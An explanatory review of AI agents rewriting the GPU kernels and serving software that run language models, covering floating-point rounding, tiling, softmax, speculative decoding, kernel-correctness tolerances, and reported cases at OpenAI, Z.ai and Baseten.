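# AI models that rewrite the GPU code that serves them: correctness and safety review

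## Kernels, floating-point numbers and the software that serves a model

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, other software must load the weights onto a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip, feed in a user's words and read out a reply. All the software between the request and the reply makes up the serving stack. Kernels do the arithmetic in this stack. They are small programs that run on the chip, and each carries out one step of the model's computation. (An operating system's kernel is something different.) A faster kernel makes the model cheaper to run without changing the weights. AI models have begun to write such kernels, even for themselves. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote the production kernels behind GPT‑5.6.

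Checking that a rewritten kernel still computes the right result is harder than it sounds, because computers round almost every fraction they store, and two kernels that both follow the right formula can round differently.

### From a request to a token

ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers, describes what happens when someone types a question into ChatGPT. The text first reaches ordinary servers, which check the account and convert the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. A router then picks one of many GPU machines. It favours lightly loaded machines, but also the one that handled the earlier part of the same conversation, because that machine still holds results that any other would have to compute again.

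Once a request reaches the GPU machine, a serving program handles it. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes one such program, the open-source vLLM. Each request joins a queue, and a scheduler selects a new batch of requests to run together at every step, so a new request doesn't have to wait for all the old ones to finish. Batching is efficient because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory at each step anyway and can use them for many requests at once.

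Each step is one forward pass. The tokens enter as lists of numbers, go through the layers of the network (mostly matrix multiplications), and come out as a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer includes an operation called attention, which gives a token information from the tokens before it. Attention uses three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and combines the values in those proportions.

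The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the reply grows, so the serving program stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. vLLM allocates this memory in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt takes up two blocks.

Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass and fills the cache. Arithmetic usually limits its speed. Decoding follows, and each pass processes only the most recent token. According to Gordic, loading data limits decoding speed, because the GPU must load all the weights and the cache to produce a single token. ByteByteGo reports that OpenAI runs prefill and decoding on separate machines because the two workloads differ so much.

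At the end of each pass, the program converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. If the temperature setting is zero, it takes the most likely token instead. It appends the token to the text and runs another pass, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Many systems speed this up with a draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all of them in one pass and keeps those it accepts.

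### Kernels and the cost of moving data

A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NVIDIA's A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, and 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory in each of 108 processing units, at an estimated 19 terabytes a second. A kernel loads its inputs from main memory, computes on the chip and writes the outputs back.

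A model with ten billion weights of two bytes each occupies 20 gigabytes. At 2 terabytes a second, the A100 needs ten milliseconds to read those weights once, so a decode pass for a single user takes at least that long, however fast the arithmetic units are. Engineers call such an operation memory-bound. An operation whose arithmetic takes longer than its memory traffic, such as the multiplication of two large matrices, is compute-bound. The difference depends on the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved, and Dao and colleagues classify most operations in a transformer (the usual design of a language model) as memory-bound.

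Much of kernel writing is about moving less data, and one way to do that is to fuse kernels. If one kernel doubles every number in a list and another adds one to each, the list travels to the chip and back twice. A single kernel that does both needs only one round trip. In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) fused two operations that often come at the end of a forward pass: converting scores into probabilities and finding the few highest. These steps usually run separately and access memory five times for each score. The fused kernel accesses memory once per score and ran up to about five times as fast on an NVIDIA V100.

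Tiling cuts a large computation into pieces that fit in on-chip memory. Attention over N tokens produces an N-by-N table of scores. For the early OpenAI model GPT‑2, N is 1,024 and each query holds d = 64 numbers, so the table has about a million entries, sixteen times as many as all the queries together. A plain implementation writes this table to main memory, reads it back to compute the attention weights, then writes the weights out and reads them again. FlashAttention, a kernel by Dao and colleagues, loads the queries, keys and values tile by tile, finishes each tile on the chip and never writes the full table to main memory. The plain method's main-memory accesses grow in proportion to Nd + N², and FlashAttention's grow in proportion to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. For typical models d² is many times smaller than M, so FlashAttention needs far fewer accesses.

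Dao and colleagues measured the effect on an A100, with a medium-sized GPT‑2, over a forward pass plus the backward pass that training requires:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The new kernel did more arithmetic than the old one but took less than a fifth of the time. The extra arithmetic is in the backward pass, which serving never runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic in the forward pass stays the same, and the whole gain there comes from reduced memory traffic.

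These gains depend on the chip. The best tile size depends on the on-chip memory, which varies from one GPU generation to the next, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes. *TokenSpeed-Kernel*, a PyTorch article about a library of serving kernels, says that the fastest kernel also depends on the model's design, the shape of the data, the number format and whether the task is prefill or decoding. Kernels can therefore be rewritten whenever these conditions change, and the gains can be large. The article compares two sets of kernels for one open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, on an AMD GPU. One set was written in Triton, an open-source language for GPU kernels that OpenAI maintains, and was meant to run on many chips. The other was written in Gluon, a lower-level relative of Triton, and was tailored to that GPU. The Gluon set produced 1.6 to 3.6 times as many tokens per second.

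### Floating-point numbers

Nearly all of this arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. An NVIDIA white paper on the subject gives the example of −192, which is −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5. Its sign is negative, its exponent is 7 and its fraction is 0.5, because the format doesn't store the leading 1.

The fraction has a fixed number of bits, so there are as many representable numbers between 1 and 2 as between 1,024 and 2,048. The gaps between neighbouring numbers therefore double at every power of two. When the exact result of an operation falls between two of these numbers, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearer one or, if the result is exactly halfway, to the one whose last bit is zero.

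Four floating-point formats matter for serving, and one of them, the 8-bit format FP8, comes in two versions. NVIDIA, Arm and Intel jointly proposed both versions in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022).

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
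| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but fp16 has finer steps and bf16 has a wider range. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data to move, so the ten-billion-weight model above would need five milliseconds per reading instead of ten. Fusing and tiling rearrange a computation but keep its formula, whereas a narrower format replaces the numbers themselves with coarser ones.

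How much harm that does depends on which values are converted and how they are scaled. Programs multiply each block of data by a scaling factor before converting it to fp8, so that the values fit the format's range. With such factors, Micikevicius and colleagues converted the inputs of the matrix multiplications in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to fp8, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.19 to 10.29. In another test on the same model, they also converted the values that pass from layer to layer and used one scale for everything. No choice of scale was good enough, and one gave a perplexity of 12.59.

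A kernel that adds up many numbers keeps a running total, called the accumulator, whose format determines how much rounding error builds up. Suppose a kernel adds a thousand ones in bf16. From 256 upwards, neighbouring bf16 numbers are at least 2 apart, so 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds back to 256. The total therefore stays at 256 instead of reaching 1,000. This is why matrix-multiplication instructions commonly take 16-bit inputs and return fp32 results.

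### Why the order of addition matters

Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows why with three-digit decimal numbers. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but a machine limited to three significant digits stores 1,250. Which digits are lost depends on the order of addition.

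The same thing happens in fp32, at larger sizes. Between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million) neighbouring fp32 numbers are 2²⁶⁻²³ = 8 apart. Now add three numbers in two ways:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −99,999,999, but the nearest fp32 number is −100,000,000, so rounding removes the 1. Goldberg shows the same effect with 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1 in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, and insists that programming languages must respect the brackets a programmer writes.

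Fast kernels often change how the numbers in a sum are grouped. To add four products, a simple loop computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄. A GPU may instead compute (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄), because it can calculate the two halves at the same time. Both methods, which NVIDIA describes, follow the international standard for floating-point arithmetic exactly, but they can give different answers. Longer sums can be grouped in more ways. For example, a kernel can split a hundred numbers into five groups of twenty, sum each group on a different processing unit and then add the five subtotals.

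Even merging one multiplication with one addition can change the result. NVIDIA gives the example of computing x² − 1 for x = 1.0008 with five significant digits. Rounding after the multiplication and again after the subtraction gives 0.0016000. A fused instruction, which is faster and rounds only once, gives 0.0016006, closer to the true value of 0.00160064.

The differences come from changes in the order of operations, not from randomness, and a rewritten kernel will very often change that order. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

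### A softmax computed in blocks

Softmax is the function that turns scores into shares, both inside attention and when the model picks a token. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Large scores are a problem, because e⁸⁹ is already beyond the largest fp32 number. Programs therefore subtract the highest score from all of them first, which leaves the shares unchanged. For the row 1, 2, 3, 4 the highest score is 4, and the denominator is

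e⁻³ + e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.050 + 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.553.

This seems to require the whole row, since no one knows the maximum before seeing the last score. A tiled kernel such as FlashAttention sees only one block at a time. Milakov and Gimelshein found a way round this: keep a running maximum and a running sum, and correct the sum whenever the maximum changes. If one block has maximum m₁ and sum d₁, and another has m₂ and d₂, then the two together have

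m = max(m₁, m₂) and d = d₁ × e^(m₁ − m) + d₂ × e^(m₂ − m).

The kernel can split the row into two blocks, (1, 2) and (3, 4). The first block has a maximum of 2, and its exponentials relative to that maximum sum to e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.368. The second has a maximum of 4 and the same sum relative to its own maximum. The overall maximum is 4, so the kernel multiplies the first sum by e²⁻⁴ = e⁻², which gives 0.185, and leaves the second unchanged. The total is 0.185 + 1.368 = 1.553, as before. If a programmer forgot the factor e⁻², the total would be 2.736, and the last score's share would drop from 64 per cent to 37 per cent.

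In exact arithmetic, this rule gives the same denominator regardless of where the blocks are split or the order in which the kernel combines them. In fp32, the last bit or two of the result may differ even if the code is correct, because the block version performs an extra multiplication and groups its additions differently from the direct sum.

### How an agent rewrites a kernel

A language model on its own only produces tokens. To work on code, it needs a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the output to it. The model and this program together are called a coding agent. An agent usually optimises a kernel in a loop similar to the one human kernel writers use.

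The agent starts from an existing kernel and proposes a new version, say with a different tile size or with two steps fused. If the code fails to compile, the agent uses the error message in its next attempt. If it compiles, the agent runs the kernel on test inputs and compares the output with that of a reference implementation, a slow and simple version of the same operation whose output is treated as correct. Because of rounding, the test normally accepts small differences. If the kernel passes, the agent times it. A faster kernel replaces the old one as the starting point for the next round. The agent discards kernels that are slower or fail the test.

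The library that PyTorch describes has tools for this kind of work, designed with agents in mind: a numerical check against a reference, a stand-alone timing test, and a registry from which the serving program selects kernels automatically. A kernel that runs fast in isolation may not make the service faster. The OpenAI engineers whom ByteByteGo interviewed had learned to test with the kinds of traffic found in production, because some changes that looked like improvements offline could do harm there.

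## What it means for a model to optimise its own serving stack

The loop of proposing, testing and timing kernels works with any model that writes good enough code. It becomes self-optimisation when that model also runs on the finished kernels, because the model is then acting as a coding agent on its own serving software. Its weights don't change, so it learns nothing from the process.

Cases differ in degree, in three ways. The model that writes the code may be the same one that runs on it, or only a related model. People may pick the kernel and the target, or they may set a broad aim, such as lower cost, and leave the agent to find the savings. A person may have to approve each change before users' requests run on it, or the change may only need to pass its tests.

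### Weights, other models and compilers

A model that edits its own weights is doing something different from optimising its serving stack. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment in which an open model received its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice problems and the means to run itself, then rewrote some of the weights without any training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The Rio Times also reports that the model withdrew its edit in five of eight consecutive sessions, and that every session started again from the original weights. The gains therefore didn't build on each other, although Liu describes accuracy that only rises over the eight sessions.

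The weight edit succeeded because it changed the model's answers, whereas a kernel rewrite has gone wrong if it changes them in any way that matters.

One model can also modify another. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT‑6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Similarly, a model can optimise the software that serves a different model. The agentic system in Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) generates and validates kernels, but this is self-optimisation only if the kernels serve the model that writes them. Tuning another model's kernels takes the same skills and tests as tuning one's own, but self-optimisation adds feedback. Faster kernels let the same hardware run more of the model's own optimisation work, and a faulty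 kernel can affect the model that writes and checks the next one.

Software was tuning kernels long before language models could. A machine-learning compiler generates kernels from a description of a computation, and an autotuner tries different settings on the target chip. Suppose a kernel template allows four tile heights, four tile widths and three ways of scheduling memory loads. The autotuner can time all 48 combinations and keep the fastest. Every combination should compute the formula that people wrote into the template, so an autotuner won't drop the correction factor from a softmax unless the template already lacks it. An agent can write any program, so it may find a restructuring that no template covers, but it may also get the formula wrong.

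Agents and compilers such as TVM can work together. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026) asks whether agents make these compilers unnecessary and quotes TVM's developers, who think the compilers are still needed. They want agents to build on a small, stable compiler and shared tools, so that agents don't have to recreate this machinery for each kernel. Barber explains that cost is part of the argument, because optimising a kernel is a search, and every step an agent takes uses tokens and tool calls that cost money.

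### OpenAI's account of July 2026

The best-known case, which OpenAI described on 29 July 2026, involves Sol, the most capable of the three GPT‑5.6 models. Sol worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and contributed to nearly every layer of the serving stack.

OpenAI says Sol "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels". It attributes this partly to having trained GPT‑5.6 to write and improve kernels in Triton and Gluon. Sol also worked on the forward pass as a whole. Even when each kernel is fast, GPUs can sit idle because of unnecessary memory traffic, waiting between steps or awkward data layouts, so Sol looked for work that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. These efforts, together with what OpenAI calls broader kernel advancements, cut end-to-end serving costs by 20 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that saving came from the rewritten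 kernels. To help check the kernels, OpenAI invested in verification tools such as the Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan), which tests a kernel's algebra with integers.

Sol also improved its own draft model. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features, then launched and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 per cent. The training changed the weights of the draft model, which is part of the serving stack, but not Sol's own weights.

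The third area was load balancing, which happens at three levels. OpenAI first chooses where in the world to send a request, and to what type of chip. Within a cluster, it then spreads requests over many running copies of the model, and within each copy it divides the work among chips and parts of the network. Sol helped to analyse production traffic, find imbalances that people had overlooked and test new routing strategies. OpenAI says this "dramatically" reduced costs but gives no number. The work closest to ordinary autotuning was on settings for batching, splitting the model across chips and managing the KV cache. Sol generated and evaluated settings fitted to particular workloads. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to tune systematically.

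OpenAI's wording suggests that Sol worked more independently on some of these tasks than on others. OpenAI uses "autonomously" for the kernel rewrites and the interventions during draft-model training, but says that Sol "helps us" with load balancing and describes what "we were able to" do with Sol in configuration.

The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot be added. A 20 per cent cut in cost means the same money buys 25 per cent more output, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. If "token-generation efficiency" means tokens per unit of computing time, a 15 per cent gain lowers the cost of generating each token by about 13 per cent, since 1/1.15 ≈ 0.87, but does not change the cost of reading the prompt.

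OpenAI gives no baseline for either figure. It might have compared the new stack with the one that served GPT‑5.5, with GPT‑5.6's stack before Sol began, or with the best version human engineers had written. Only the last comparison would show how much Sol added to what people could do. OpenAI also doesn't report how many kernels Sol rewrote, how many attempts failed, what errors the checks found or who reviewed the code. The number of failed attempts matters because even if a test catches 99 out of every 100 faulty kernels, about ten will pass if an agent produces a thousand faulty ones.

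A press report claims that every kernel goes through review before launch, but that claim isn't in OpenAI's post. It is also absent from Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*, which draws on written answers from OpenAI's staff and repeats the 20 and 15 per cent figures. People may well review the kernels, but OpenAI's published account doesn't establish that they do.

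### Z.ai's GLM-5.3 agent

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, has said more about what went wrong and how its agent found it. Tang Jie, the chief scientist for its GLM models, described the work in a September 2026 post on X. APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* summarises the post and an account from his team. Z.ai had moved a new model, GLM‑5.3‑Flash, onto a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Two weeks after its first run there, the model was handling all production traffic, and throughput had risen to 3.2 times its initial level. An agent driven by GLM‑5.3 analysed bottlenecks, proposed changes and wrote part of the code.

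Tang calls this a model that helps to optimise its own serving, which is a little loose. According to APPSO, the agent ran on GLM‑5.3 and the system served GLM‑5.3‑Flash. These are different models, with Flash priced at about a tenth of GLM‑5.3, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), describes Flash as optimising its own infrastructure. If APPSO's more detailed account is right, GLM‑5.3 tuned the serving software of a related model.

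The threefold gain is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 20 per cent. Z.ai measured it against the first working version on unfamiliar hardware, where some kernels didn't exist and, as 凤凰网 reports, engineers often had to guess what the documentation left out. Such a version leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas OpenAI had been improving its stack for years. Many of Z.ai's changes also had little to do with kernels. The team recomputed some values instead of storing them, split the model across each machine's chips, stored the cache in a mix of number formats and ran separate stages of the work on separate machines. Engineers and the agent worked on these changes together, and the reports don't say how much of the gain came from the agent.

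Tang's main lesson is that the agent needed better feedback. It seldom got stuck because it couldn't write the code; more often it didn't know why something had got worse. A message that throughput has fallen by 20 per cent doesn't show which layer is responsible or what to measure next, and a full benchmark takes hours. The team therefore gave the agent smaller checks it could call directly, to test whether a computation is correct, show where the time goes, or compare options under particular conditions. According to 凤凰网, each signal has to take little time and compute to produce, be objectively checkable, and be tied to something specific, such as one kernel or one code path.

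Two of the results concern speed. The serving program was supposed to transfer KV-cache data while it sent tokens to other parts of the network, but the two jobs never overlapped. The agent traced the calls from Python into C++ and found a code path that never released Python's global interpreter lock, which lets only one thread run at a time. Fixing this cut the transfer overhead from more than 30 per cent to under 1 per cent. The agent also noticed that a decoding kernel divided its work in a way that ran the same normalisation four times. It reorganised the kernel, which then ran 1.71 times as fast. The idea came from patterns it had extracted from open-source kernels.

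The other result was an accuracy fault in KDA (Kimi Delta Attention) that became serious only with long inputs. Ordinary attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. KDA compresses the earlier tokens into a state matrix of fixed size, which it updates as it processes the input. To handle a very long prompt, the serving program splits it into segments, processes these on different chips and then merges their state matrices in order. The merges used TF32, a format with the exponent range of fp32 but only 10 fraction bits, as many as fp16. Each merge starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so the errors accumulate.

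Longer prompts need more merges, so rounding errors can build up. Rounding to 10 fraction bits changes a number by at most about 0.05 per cent. If each merge added an error of that size in the same direction, two merges would shift the result by 0.1 per cent and a hundred merges by about 5 per cent. Real errors partly cancel, and the matrices can shrink or magnify them, but most of the problem will still not show up with a short prompt. APPSO reports that the agent found the problem by comparing the results of different execution paths and tracing the discrepancy to the merging step. The formula was right, but the number format was too coarse for that many merges. The fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library, which suggests that other users of the library had the same fault.

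According to Tang, people define the goals, build the feedback environment and review every high-risk change. The published accounts don't explain who decides that a change is high-risk, or what happens to the other changes.

Tang also says that Z.ai is still far from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system does the same again. He thinks, however, that "the smallest loop" now exists, in which the model optimises the system that serves it. He is right to be cautious, because faster serving lets GLM‑5.3 make more attempts in a day but doesn't make each attempt any better. The loop could improve the model's abilities only through training, and Z.ai's team does suggest that completed engineering tasks could become training data for the next generation. The company also has a financial interest in the idea. A week earlier it had raised 33.5 billion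 yuan, and 凤凰网 reports that it had earmarked 60 per cent of the money for recursive self-improvement.

### Forerunners and neighbouring cases

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. An announced kernel speedup is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kernel's share of the total running time. Because this kernel was used for training rather than serving, the work falls just outside self-optimisation in the strict sense, but the method is much the same.

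The clearest example of a model optimising its own serving stack may come from Baseten, a company that hosts open models for its customers. Latent Space's *The Inference Engineering Masterclass* (2026), an interview with Philip Kiely and Ali Taha of Baseten, discusses how GLM‑5.2 helped to optimise the kernels that serve GLM‑5.2. The model was trained by a different company, Z.ai. When a model is open, the company that changes its kernels may have had no part in developing the model or evaluating its safety.

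Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip for running models, would be an obvious place for an agent to work because it needs new kernels. Friar (2026) reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that the chip delivered more peak throughput per kilowatt and lower latency than the commercial systems in a public benchmark, but she doesn't mention who or what wrote its kernels. The results she cites are for GPT‑OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, so even if Sol had written the kernels behind them, it would have been optimising code that serves other models.

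A platform announced in December 2026 goes further in automating the release of changes. AutoInference (2026), a Toronto company, sells the platform, which monitors a customer's traffic, simulates how different set-ups would perform, has AI agents test the best candidates for speed and accuracy, and deploys the winner. It keeps tuning as conditions change. The company claims up to ten times the performance on the same hardware, but doesn't claim that the customer's model does the tuning.

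| Case | Which model writes code for which | Who sets the goal | Who approves the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT‑5.6 Sol, for GPT‑5.6 | OpenAI sets the aim; Sol finds some of the targets | Not stated |
| Z.ai, September 2026 | GLM‑5.3, for GLM‑5.3‑Flash | Engineers | Engineers, for high-risk changes |
| AutoInference, December 2026 | Unnamed agents, for customers' models | Customers | The platform, within limits that customers set |

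A high grade in one column doesn't imply a high grade in the others. AutoInference automates release the most, but there is no sign that any model in its system is working on its own serving stack. The last column matters most for kernel correctness, and OpenAI leaves it blank.

### Which changes can alter an answer

Some changes to the serving stack do not change the arithmetic. OpenAI moved much of its agents' traffic to connections that stay open, so an agent sends only what is new at each turn. Engineering Leadership reports that tasks ran roughly 40 per cent faster as a result. Z.ai's repair of the KV-cache transfers is another example. Both changes affect when data arrives but, if the code works, do not alter the data.

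Load balancing does not quite belong in this group, because merely moving requests around can change the last bits of a result. OpenAI's routing takes the type of chip into account, and two types of chip may add the same numbers in a different order. Routing also determines which requests share a batch, and some kernels group their additions differently for different batch sizes.

Fusing, tiling and running steps in parallel change only the rounding, and the model usually still picks the same token. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

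Switching to a coarser number format is a deliberate change to the values. Z.ai's mixed-format cache gives up some precision to fit more into memory. Latent Space reports an experiment at Baseten in which storing more of GLM‑5.2 in a coarser format raised throughput by 20 per cent and preserved its benchmark quality, because errors from different layers could cancel out. But a benchmark score is an average, so it can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. Converting weights in this way also fits the definition of self-optimisation less clearly, because the stored numbers change. However, the model learns nothing new, and engineers treat the conversion as part of serving. Kiely says that Baseten repeats it for each new model and calibrates it to avoid making the model less intelligent.

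A rewritten kernel can have any of these effects, and it can also compute the wrong thing. A new draft model is less risky under the standard acceptance rule, even though it proposes many of the words that users read.

### Why a bad draft model does less harm than a bad kernel

In the arrangement that Taha describes to Latent Space, the draft model proposes three tokens at a time. The standard rule for accepting or rejecting them compares two probabilities. Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to a token x, and p(x) the probability that the main model gives to it. The draft model draws x according to q. The server then

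- accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x));
- otherwise throws x away and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

The server always keeps a token proposed by the draft model if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model does. If the main model gives it a lower probability, the server sometimes rejects it and picks a replacement from the tokens that the main model rates as more probable than the draft model does.

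The two steps together reproduce p exactly. The chance of drawing x and accepting it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The overall chance of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. After a rejection, the server picks x with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)) divided by that same sum. The sum cancels when the two probabilities are multiplied, so the chance that x arrives as a replacement is max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding this to the chance that x is drawn and accepted gives p(x), whatever q was.

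Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the main model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A good draft model might give 0.6 and 0.4. The server accepts every "yes" the draft model proposes and three-quarters of the "no"s, since 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. It rejects the other "no"s, which are 0.1 of all proposals, and replaces each with "yes", the only token whose probability is too low in the draft model. "Yes" therefore comes out with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the same as in the main model.

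A bad draft model might instead give "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "no" 0.9. The server still accepts every "yes", but only a third of the "no"s. It replaces the rejected "no"s, which make up 0.6 of all drafted tokens, with "yes". The output is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", the same as before.

A bad draft model slows generation. The server accepts 90 per cent of the good model's proposals and 40 per cent of the bad one's. If a is the acceptance rate and every token behaves like this one, three proposals yield on average 1 + a + a² + a³ tokens for each pass of the main model. The 1 counts the token that the main model always supplies, either as a replacement or after the last accepted proposal. The good draft model gives 3.4 tokens per pass and the bad one 1.6. Kiely gives the example of a draft model trained for coding, which produces a slower answer when it has to help summarise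 the Harry Potter books.

The guarantee holds only if the code that accepts or replaces the draft model's proposals is correct and follows the exact acceptance rule. A looser rule would gain speed by accepting more proposals, but it would also change the output. OpenAI doesn't specify which rule it uses, so the guarantee may not apply to Sol's new draft model.

By contrast, a faulty kernel in the main model changes p. Suppose that a bug makes the main model give "yes" and "no" 0.5 each, while the good draft model is still in place. The server now accepts five-sixths of the "yes" proposals and all of the "no" proposals, and it replaces the rejected ones, a tenth of all proposals, with "no". Each token therefore comes out with probability 0.5, which exactly reproduces the main model's wrong distribution. Since the server still accepts 90 per cent of the proposals, the system runs as fast as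 it did when the answers were right.

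## When two kernels count as computing the same thing

A faulty kernel changes the main model's probabilities, but a correct kernel that rounds differently also changes them very slightly. Before an agent can test a rewritten kernel, someone has to decide which differences matter. Engineers use five standards. They may require the new kernel to produce identical bits, come close to the reference results, follow an equivalent formula, satisfy a written list of properties, or leave the distribution of the model's text unchanged. A kernel can meet some of these standards and fail others, so the choice of standard determines which faults a test can find.

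### Identical bits

Two kernels are bitwise identical if their outputs match bit for bit on every input they should handle. A rewritten kernel that adds the same numbers in the same order, but fetches them from memory earlier, meets this standard. One that adds them in pairs instead of one after another usually fails, because floating-point addition isn't associative.

Requiring bit-for-bit identical output removes the need to choose an error threshold, but the new kernel then reproduces any errors in the original. For example, if the original computes softmax without first subtracting the highest score, it overflows on large scores, and a kernel that matches it bit for bit overflows on them too.

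Two kernels can return the same bits even if they use different formulas. In fp32, a kernel that returns x and one that returns x + x/2³⁰ give the same bits for every x. The extra term is always less than half the gap to the next fp32 number, so rounding removes it.

### Closeness within a tolerance

The usual tolerance check is PyTorch's allclose, whose formula Sarkar (2026) gives in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. It accepts an output x against a reference value y if

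|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

and every number in the output has to pass. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters most when y is near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, when y is large. A common benchmark for AI-written kernels sets both to 0.01, according to Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. A reference value of 100 then allows an error of 1.01. A reference value of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.01, ten times the value itself.

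With a tolerance of 0.01, a tiled softmax that differs from the reference only in its last bit passes easily, while the version that omits the correction factor e⁻² fails. But if a row contains 4,096 scores of similar size, each output is about 0.00024, so a kernel that returns only zeros also passes because every error is far below the tolerance. Sarkar instead computes the reference in 64-bit floating point and sets a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format.

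Errors within the tolerance can also accumulate over a series of rewrites. If an agent compares each new version with the last one it accepted, and each may differ by 1 per cent, seventy versions that all drift the same way can double the result. Every version therefore has to be compared with the same reference.

### How much rounding error to allow

A tolerance should be just wide enough to allow for the rounding errors of a correct kernel. Each addition rounds the running total up or down by at most half the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers. If N errors of size s all had the same sign, they would add up to N·s, but usually some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. When the errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined variance is N·s² and the typical combined error is √N·s. After 4,096 additions, the typical combined error is 64 times the error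 of a single addition.

Shah and Shrestha base their tolerance for sums on this rule:

4·ε·√N·scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the accumulator's format, scale is the size of the values, and the factor 4 leaves a margin. For N = 4,096, 4·√N is 256, so the tolerance in fp32 is 256 × 0.00000012, or about 0.00003 times the scale.

Measurements in *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) allow a rough check of the rule. Veit multiplied square matrices of random numbers, 16,384 on a side, in fp32 on an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU. The largest errors were about 0.005 on both. Each entry of the result sums 16,384 products and has a typical size of 128, so the rule allows an error of 4 × 0.00000012 × 128 × 128, or about 0.008. The correct kernels pass, and the tolerance isn't much wider than it needs to be.

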